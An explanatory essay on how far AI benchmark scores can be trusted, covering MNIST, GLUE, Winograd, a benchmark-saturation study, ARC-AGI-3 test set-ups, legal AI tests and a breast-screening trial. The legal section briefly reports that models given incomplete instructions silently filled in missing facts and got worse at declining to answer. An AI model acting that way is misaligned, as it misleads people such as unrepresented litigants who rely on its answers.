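On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the claims about test performance are all true. In 2012 Dan Cireşan and colleagues reported the first near-human performance, an error rate of 0.23% against an estimated 0.2% for people. The best systems now make about 13 errors in 10,000 images.

The record score of 99.87% is probably the highest this test can usefully measure. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had people check suspicious test images and found 15 with the wrong label. A system that read every image correctly would be marked wrong on those 15 and score 99.85%, slightly below the record. A system with only 13 errors must therefore have matched at least two of the wrong labels, and a higher score would not be evidence of better reading.

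MNIST covers only a small part of reading handwriting. Its digits are centred, similar in size and separate from one another, while a bank has to find the digits on a cheque before reading them. In 2019 Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer altered the test images in 15 ways, such as adding fog or drawing a zigzag line across them. People could still read the digits, but networks that were almost perfect on the original images made many more mistakes on the altered ones.

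### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Lee and colleagues note that models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman set that baseline by paying crowd workers to learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The workers averaged 87.1, and by July 2019 a model called XLNet had scored 88.4.

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and the comparison did favour the models. The people XLNet beat were beginners, whereas the models had trained on thousands of examples for most of the tasks. GLUE nevertheless left little room to measure progress, so in 2019 its designers released SuperGLUE, which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added new ones. In January 2021, less than two years later, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, passing SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8.

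GLUE's scores also hid a serious fault in the models. One of its tasks is to decide whether one sentence implies another. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues tested models trained on that task with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models usually answered that the first implied the second, apparently because the two sentences share their words. That shortcut worked well on GLUE, where a sentence usually does imply another that shares most of its words.

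### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge was more ambitious, because its designers chose the task as a stand-in for common sense. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the challenge.

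Levesque's best-known example reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A system has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. The organisers use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time on average. Levesque reasoned that a system would need to know something about trophies and suitcases to do better.

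At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, models built on Google's BERT did no better on GLUE's version of the task than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. In May 2019, Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on a set of 273 sentences, and by November another system had reached 90.1%.

How close that was to human ability depends on the baseline. The designers expected people to score near 100%, but the people David Bender tested in 2015 averaged about 92%. With only 273 sentences, a score of 90.1% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the system was roughly level with the people Bender tested and clearly below the human score the designers expected.

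The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted the outcome in an email to Davis in February 2011. He expected the challenge to attract engineers looking for "clever tricks", who would solve it without making progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, remarked that a smart graduate student could probably work it out with enough resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

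The system that scored 90.1% gives some support to Hofstadter. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on WinoGrande, their collection of about 44,000 similar problems. It scored 79.1% on WinoGrande's test questions, while people scored 94%. Part of this gap is by design, since Sakaguchi's team had removed problems that a model could solve from simple word associations. Still, a system that had common sense about trophies and suitcases should not have scored 11 points lower without those clues.

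Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving these sentences is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, and they explain why the test was weaker than it looked. One of Levesque's rules was that word associations must not give the answer away. He ruled out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. But whether two words often occur together depends on the texts being counted, and nobody had specified which texts to use.

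Good sentences were also hard to write. Davis could produce about three pairs an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences. Some researchers suggested making systems explain their answers, but *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that this would make the questions harder to write or the answers harder to grade. The challenge had appealed to people largely because it was easy to grade.

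### Saturation in 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how often leading models become impossible to tell apart on a benchmark. They went through 61 reports that AI companies published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others to cover more kinds of test. The final 60 are text-only and include GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and LegalBench. For each one, 23 researchers recorded the top five scores, its age, its size and how its designers built it.

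A benchmark is called saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. It is called stagnated when the top scores are indistinguishable but still far below the ceiling. The difference mattered in the 2024 round of CASP, where progress had stopped near the ceiling for single proteins but far below it for RNA. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. Neither definition depends on human performance, because reliable human scores are often missing and models can still differ from one another after they have all surpassed people.

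To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here m is the number of test items that the formula counts. The saturation index S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The team sorts benchmarks into five bins, from "very low" (under 0.01) to "very high" (0.9 or more).

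Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. The share scoring at least 0.7 was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. This trend was not statistically significant, but a sample of benchmarks in current use may understate it, because companies stop reporting the most worn-out tests. Age did have a consistent effect in a second analysis that controlled for other properties, though 60 benchmarks are few for separating so many influences.

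Several features that designers rely on made no visible difference:

- Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests.
- Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the gap.
- Tests that keep their answers private were about as saturated as public ones.

The finding about private tests rests on only four of them. Even if all four had scored below 0.7, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, given that 29 of the 60 scored 0.7 or more. The study could therefore hardly have detected any protection from secrecy. Secrecy also prevents only the saturation caused by leaked or memorised answers. If several companies build models that are equally good at a task, their scores will converge on a private test too.

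Benchmarks written by experts looked more durable than others of the same age. One example was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, which the study counted as unsaturated, though its later editions held up poorly in 2026.

### How far to trust the saturation index

Suppose the best model on a 2,500-item benchmark scores 0.90 and the fifth-best scores 0.88. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, which is 50 here. The standard error is then 0.063, R is 0.32 and S is about 0.90, which puts the benchmark in the "very high" bin. If m is instead the full 2,500, the standard error falls to 0.0088, R rises to 2.26 and S falls to about 0.006, which puts the benchmark in the "very low" bin.

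The full item count is the usual basis for calculating sampling error, and a gap of 2.26 standard errors would usually count as a real difference. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the count instead, so a benchmark would need 6.25 million items to be treated as if it had 2,500. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look far less saturated than the rest. The adjustment makes the benchmarks easier to compare, but it does not estimate how noisy they are.

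A better defence of a cautious count is that leaderboards mix results from different prompts, tools and graders. A larger test doesn't remove this noise, so the true uncertainty is bigger than the sampling error. Measuring the extra noise, for example by running the same model in several set-ups, would make this defence more convincing.

The paper's own sensitivity check compares the default with three other settings.

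| Change from the default | Correlation between the two orderings | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare the top three models, not the top five** | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| **Count every item** | 0.92 | 18.3% |
| **Treat every test as a single item** | 0.88 | 23.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues stress that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes and that most of those that switch bins move only to the next one, which is a fair defence of the order. But if every item counts, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their bin, about as many as one would expect if they were assigned at random to five equally full bins. Like the scores it is built from, the index gives a fairly reliable ranking but an unreliable level. It is safe to conclude that MATH-500 is more saturated than TruthfulQA, but the claim that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on a chosen setting.

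The five benchmarks that the paper describes in detail show how much this matters. The last column applies the same formula but counts every item.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index by default | Index with every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| **LiveBench** | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
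| **TruthfulQA** | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Counting every item does not make the bins trustworthy either. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model missed four problems and the fifth-best missed nine. That difference could easily be luck, yet it gives an index of 0.14, which falls in the "low" bin. Under the usual statistical test, two models do not differ significantly until R reaches 1.96, where S is only 0.02. The cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an R of only 0.6. To find out whether two particular models differ, one should compare their answers item by item, as with the two versions of the contract-review system.

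The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as probably stagnated. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some on which models are close to the maximum score and others on which they have stalled at lower scores.

Finally, the study found that larger tests were less saturated. But the formula for its index includes the number of items, so a larger test gets a lower index even if its top models are just as close together. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, because they measure small differences better.

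### What maintainers do next

Once the top scores bunch together, a benchmark's maintainers can release a harder version, replace the questions or retire the test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding early which signs will trigger a revision or retirement, and publishing the scores' uncertainty so that everyone can see those signs.

A harder version of a benchmark, such as SuperGLUE, gives models room to improve again, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions so that models can't memorise them, but it still had the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table. New questions of the same difficulty protect against leaks, but they don't separate models that are equally good at them.

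The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its retirements. It lists 14 evaluations as "legacy", and nine others now make up the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average that it uses to rank models. Several of the 14 have a direct successor among the nine:

| Legacy evaluation | Successor in the current index |
|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard** | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
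| **FrontierCode 1.1** | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| **CritPt** | The 40 hardest-rated problems of CritPt v2's 70 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | HLE-Diamond |

Other legacy tests, including MATH-500, the AIME school competition and the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, have no direct successor in the index. The company no longer uses them to distinguish between the best models, though they can still identify weak ones.

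Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, is on the legacy list even though it was the least saturated of the five benchmarks in the table. Its replacement has 1,000 questions instead of 2,500, which makes sampling error about 1.6 times as large. The trade is reasonable if the remaining questions are cleaner, because faulty questions distort comparisons among the best models more than the extra sampling error does.

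A refresh can also change the ranking. When the fifth version of the index came out in October 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, Gizmodo). The questions or answers are now private for 60% of the index, so the model may have lost an advantage from practising on public questions. But the new version also covers different subjects, and the physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that Chinese laboratories had not prioritised mathematics and science. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once, so the fall in rank can't show which explanation is right. Scoring the model separately on public and private questions within each subject would help distinguish them.

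ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, planned in advance to retire ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out a rule from a few examples. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85% on private puzzles, under fixed limits on computing, and announced that 2026 would be the test's last year in the official contest. The best entry in the previous contest had scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the target in 2026 and that the winner reached 91.25%. Because ARC Prize had set the target and the conditions beforehand, nobody had to argue afterwards about whether the contest was over.

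### ARC-AGI-3 under different test conditions

ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, is a set of small games. At each step a system sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and the moves it may make, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves the system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

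*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to score 100%. The same model scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard set-up.

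The two set-ups differ in what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. If a model works out on its tenth move that touching a red square opens a door, that reasoning is still available on the eleventh move with the adapter. In the standard set-up, the model has to write the discovery down or work it out again.

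OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
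| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter also lowered the cost, because the system needed fewer moves and fewer model calls. At the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% for about $41,000 in the standard set-up and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter.

The adapter gives a better idea of what the system can do in use, since a customer who wants an AI agent to do a long task would let it keep its reasoning, and the people in the human baseline could remember what they had done. But each company's adapter works differently, so a comparison between companies would partly measure their software. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models on equal terms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that set-up with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a buyer who looked only at the 100% would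 rank the two models in the wrong order for it.

The gap between models also depends on the set-up. With the adapter, the three scores in the table are within 2.5 points of one another at the top of the scale. In the standard set-up they are more than 20 points apart, so the test still separates the models well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement nevertheless described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated because of the 99.9% score.

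Other software around the model can have a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues built a system that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan moves. In July, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system reached about 99% on the public games, when the best verified score was under 8%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because developers can study the public games, while verified scores come from a partly private set. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result. Both factors raise the system's score, but they are unlikely to account for a difference of 90 points.

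ARC Prize's contest on the website Kaggle is much more restrictive, because entries must run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed open model on one graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The contest's winner scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. As of early December 2026, then, a company using its own adapter had solved the test, but no contestant limited to one graphics card had.

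Even the 100% score doesn't show how far the ability extends. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize found that it described unfamiliar games in compact logical rules of its own. This is much better evidence of reasoning than the Winograd results were, since a system has to discover each game's rules by playing. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper on the Winograd challenge, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but denied that it proved general intelligence. He expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have trouble with open-ended work, and he thinks the key question is how robust the new ability is. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that, because all its games have a definite goal and a finish. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

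## What more is needed before a score can justify use

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model can win a set of small games. Before using it to check contracts, a company would have to make several further assumptions and find evidence for each. Hospitals and courts have the same problem with other scores. Medicine has an established way to deal with it, which for breast screening meant a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Lawyers have court-accepted evidence for only one narrow task.

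### The steps from a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of a conclusion from a benchmark as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models F, written M(F), imply a conclusion I (the inference) only when combined with additional assumptions A. This approach comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane and others treat validity as a property of the conclusion, not of the test. For example, an algebra exam may be good evidence that a student can solve equations but poor evidence that she will make a good engineer.

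Four kinds of inference lead from a score to a decision. The table applies them to version B of the contract-review system, which agreed with experienced lawyers on 74% of 200 clauses.

| Step | Claim about version B | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalisation** (to new data) | B would score about 74 on fresh clauses of the same kind | The clauses are independent of B, random draws from one source, and numerous enough |
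| **Extrapolation** (to other tests) | B would do about as well on other firms' contracts | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and the score is informative about other measures |
| **Conceptualisation** (to the task itself) | B is about 74% as good as experienced lawyers at reviewing contracts | The test captures the essentials of the task, the data cover its range, and the metric reflects success |
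| **Decision** | The firm should let B work without a lawyer rereading | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, since one failed span can stop the crossing even if the others hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing its conditions, looking for evidence for and against, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so weaker ones can support a modest conclusion.

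### Following the contract-review score

Even if the 200 clauses meet every condition for generalisation, sampling error means B's true score could be anywhere between about 68 and 80. The clauses also probably violate those conditions in two ways. If B's engineers read its 52 mistakes and fixed the system, the clauses are no longer independent of it. And if the clauses came from only 20 contracts, they resemble one another and carry less information than 200 clauses from 200 contracts. New clauses from many contracts would solve both problems.

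Extrapolation is harder. In the test, 30% of the clauses are risky, but suppose only 5% of the clauses in the firm's supplier contracts are. A score of 74 could come from a cautious system or a lax one. The table shows how each would do at the firm if its error rates were the same as in the test.

| Version of B | Test score | Accuracy on 1,000 of the firm's clauses | Risky clauses missed, out of 50 |
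|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** (55 of 60 caught, 47 false alarms) | 74% | 68% | 4 |
| **Lax** (20 of 60 caught, 12 false alarms) | 74% | 89% | 33 |

The lax version would look much better in use because it rarely flags a clause and most of the firm's clauses are acceptable. The firm therefore needs both error rates, measured on its own contracts.

The claim that B can review contracts fails at the third step, even if B scores 100. A lawyer also has to notice what a contract leaves out, such as a limit on the client's liability, and the test cannot measure this because it presents one clause at a time.

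The firm can still make the narrower claim that B is good at flagging risky clauses, and ask whether to act on it. If B is the cautious version and lawyers read only the clauses it flags, they would skip about 635 of every 1,000. At $20 of a lawyer's time per clause, the firm would save $12,700 and miss about four risky clauses that a perfect reader would have caught. It would save money overall only if a missed clause costs less than roughly $3,000 on average, and it cannot learn that cost from the benchmark.

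B might also do worse on contracts from small suppliers who write their own terms, so the savings could harm particular clients. Over several years, junior lawyers who no longer read ordinary contracts may become worse at noticing B's mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat interpreting a score and acting on it as separate questions, so these problems could rule out the arrangement without changing what the score means. The firm could still use B as a second reader after a lawyer, where its mistakes do little harm and weaker evidence is enough.

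### How practitioners use scores

In *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. Eight worked in research, three in policy and eight on products, including a nurse and a venture capitalist.

All 19 used scores to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better model was good enough. For researchers, beating the previous best was usually success in itself, and one said a paper that didn't would not get published. People in product and policy jobs needed to know how a model would perform in a particular use. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Another asked what a buyer should make of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70 and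 80%. The buyer might need to wait for a model that scores 95 or 99%, or might learn that people score only 60%.

Interviewees mostly blamed a mismatch between the tests and real use. A researcher working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. Someone who built safety tests for a company couldn't use public ones because the company had its own definition of safe behaviour. In-house tests often fell short too, partly because developers can't foresee everything people will do with a product. Speech recognition was an exception because its standard metric, the share of words a system gets wrong, is close to what users care about, so the third step in the chain is small.

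Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A low score could end a project, while a high one usually led to more testing. This is a sensible way to use a benchmark if a system must meet every condition to justify its use, since failing one can be enough to reject it, while passing one doesn't show that it meets the others.

Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and few of the interviewees had rejected benchmarks altogether. The interviews are also self-reports, so they can't establish that the sceptics made better choices. As evidence for that, Hardy and colleagues point to a study of five AI tools in an American hospital. None of the tools met the expectations raised by their accuracy against expert labels.

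### Legal problems that no lawyer has prepared

Researchers often justify work on legal AI by the hope that it will help people who can't afford a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that benchmark scores can't support this hope, because lawyers have already done much of the work before a model sees the question, by putting the facts in order, removing irrelevant details and identifying the legal issue.

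Suppose a benchmark question states that a tenant complained in writing about a broken heater on 3 March and received an eviction notice on 10 March. The tenant might write three paragraphs about the landlord's rudeness and leave out her written complaint because she doesn't know it matters. A model could answer the benchmark question perfectly but never ask her whether she had complained in writing. Lou and Shin call answering the prepared question "legal reasoning" and drawing out the missing facts "lawyering". They regard scores on prepared questions as an upper bound on how well a model will do for someone without a lawyer.

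Many people are in the tenant's position. In about three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year, at least one side has no lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had none.

Lou and Shin cite general AI research in which models given incomplete instructions silently filled in the missing facts 41.1% of the time. They also cite a study in which training that improved reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. The kind of training that raises scores on legal benchmarks might therefore make a model less safe for someone who leaves out an important fact, though nobody has measured this across legal fields.

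Lou and Shin's own experiment is a small first attempt. They gave three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exams. They then added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word, or mixed in sentences describing beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' order sometimes changed. With 100 questions, a score can move by nearly 10 points by chance, so the changes in order may be noise. The models were also far weaker than those available in late 2026, and few people misspell every second word. Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions and offer the experiment as an example of how to test the problem.

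They go too far in saying that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions prepared by lawyers. Shi and colleagues had models question confused clients who left out important facts, and most of LexRubric's questions came from real enquiries. But neither test gives a model the same case in both a lawyer's words and a client's, which would measure the gap.

Lou and Shin accept that the usual benchmarks may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer writes the question and checks the answer. They also have some value for everyone else, since a model that fails on a clear question is unlikely to do well on a muddled one. *There's No Free Benchmark* also argues for public legal tests on the grounds that outsiders know very little about how commercial legal tools work or perform. Without such tests, buyers would depend even more on what vendors tell them.

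### When the law changes after the test

A Thai woman died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused the claim because the law's list of heirs did not include siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies today's law will therefore allow the sister's claim, an answer that can be wrong for her case but right for a newer one.

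*NitiBench+*, a Thai legal benchmark by Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), checked 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that legislators have since amended or repealed. It also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that none graded whether a model had used the right version of the law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) similarly argues that legal tests usually give the model the applicable law as if it were settled, although finding out which law applies is a central part of legal work.

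The effect on scores is moderate. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models either the law in force when the court decided or the current text. On a 10-point scale, the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 where legislators had amended the law and by 0.79 where they had repealed it. Changes of wording alone made no difference, while changes to the rule itself lowered the average by 0.45. A moderate drop in the average can still include cases where the outcome reverses, such as the sister's claim, which goes from lost to won.

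Benchmarks go out of date at different rates. An earlier benchmark by the same group was written for the law of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were outdated, so a recent test of a stable code may remain usable for some time. But half of the Thai decisions from the 2010s cited a section that legislators rewrote within five years. A benchmark built from old judgments can penalise a model for answers that are correct under current law, so a buyer should ask for the date of the law it tests as well as the score.

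### Local tests and regular retesting

Williams proposes that legal organisations test AI tools on their own documents, using shared software that standardises the method and keeps client data private. They would measure error rates for each task, because a rate of invented citations that is tolerable in an exploratory memo is unacceptable in a court filing. Users would retest whenever the tool, the law or the documents changed. Williams also cites a proposal for a "living benchmark" that maintainers would rerun every quarter.

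Local tests avoid much of the extrapolation that made the contract-review score hard to use, but they take a lot of lawyers' time. Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that B misses fewer than 5% of risky clauses. B would have to catch every one of about 60 risky clauses, because a system that missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. If one clause in 20 is risky, lawyers have to read about 1,200 clauses to find those 60. Testing every quarter would mean reading about 4,800 clauses a year, which a large firm might manage but a legal aid office probably couldn't.

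Williams notes that small private trials don't produce shared evidence either, because each uses different methods and the results are usually unpublished. At a 2025 meeting of law librarians, who often choose research tools for firms and universities, panellists asked vendors to disclose more and suggested an industry standard. According to Legaltech Monitor's *At Law Librarians Annual Meeting Panel Tackles the Challenge of Benchmarking AI* (2025), they wanted to model it on the SOC 2 report, an independent audit of a software company's security. They expected vendors to agree only under pressure from the largest law firms.

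Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* reports a point from Neel Guha, one of LegalBench's creators: when data are confidential and testing is expensive, the results depend on who does the testing and what incentives they have. Official approval doesn't solve this problem. Williams explains that when the New York court system approves an AI tool for its staff, the approval means that the tool is technically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

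Courts do accept measured error rates for one kind of software, which sorts documents in lawsuits. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, and a large case may involve hundreds of thousands. Reviewers check a random sample and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Williams says this works because the set of documents is fixed, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. The sample comes from the documents the software has to sort, so nobody needs to extrapolate from other cases.

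An AI-written legal brief has none of these advantages. A reader can check whether the cases it cites exist, but must redo the research to learn whether it missed an important one. A good result on one brief is also only weak evidence that the next will be good.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Hospitals could have faced the same uncertainty about AI that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a trial that compared this routine with one in which AI did part of the work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two routines between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

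Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, two read those that scored 10, and the software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested a workflow that combined radiologists and software.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years after the last one. These include cancers that screening missed, so the rate reflects mistakes that nobody notices on the day. Because AI was meant to save radiologists' time, the trial tested whether the new routine was acceptably close to the old one, a non-inferiority design. The researchers decided in advance that the new routine would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

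| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Sensitivity** (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (about 82 against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and the routine passed because the top of that interval is below the 20% limit. The result is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, but weak evidence that it prevented any interval cancers. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

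The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but part of it may come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, which with AI was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, but finding any that would never have caused harm only exposed women to unnecessary treatment.

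There are some signs that the benefit was real. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer that had yet to spread beyond where it started, which is more likely to be harmless. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75) than without it (89). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers found were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of genuine benefit. Longer follow-up would give a better answer, particularly on deaths.

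### What earlier test results could and could not show

Before the trial, researchers had many results from stored mammograms. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's advice on AI, reports that AI did better than radiologists in studies where they read a set of test images, but only as well as the readings radiologists had originally made in real screening programmes. In the test-image studies, AI scored 0.87 against the radiologists' 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

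The absolute scores were an even poorer guide. In one test-image study, radiologists with AI correctly cleared 79% of the women without cancer, while in the Swedish trial they cleared 98.5%. At the first study's rate, the trial would have had about 14 times as many false alarms. Test sets usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and radiologists who know they are taking a test may be quicker to suspect cancer.

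Studies of complete screening programmes come closer to real use. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* ran a commercial system on 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018 and simulated replacing the first of two radiologists with it. Biopsies or two years of follow-up had shown which women had cancer, so the study could estimate how many of those cancers the software would have flagged. Such simulations are useful for deciding whether a system deserves a trial.

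But the radiologists in the Danish records had never seen the software's output. If they had, they might have trusted it too much, ignored its correct warnings or looked more carefully because of them, and a simulation can't show which. Nobody acted on the extra warnings, so it also can't show whether doing so would have led to fewer interval cancers.

Even trials don't answer every question about AI in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews three prospective studies. MASAI used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each examination, a second Swedish study used it to replace one of two radiologists, and a Korean study used it to help radiologists who worked alone. The review calculates an average improvement in cancer detection of 13% but advises against using that average, because the studies tested different uses of AI, so a hospital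 has to find the study that matches its own way of working.

### Whether trials are too slow

MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the main result. In that time, Transpara's maker moved from version 1.7, which the trial used, to version 2.1. Language models change much faster. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra. If regulators demanded a trial for every version, they would always be approving obsolete systems.

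Waiting can also harm patients. If AI finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened and the extra cancers are clinically important, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening for each year of delay.

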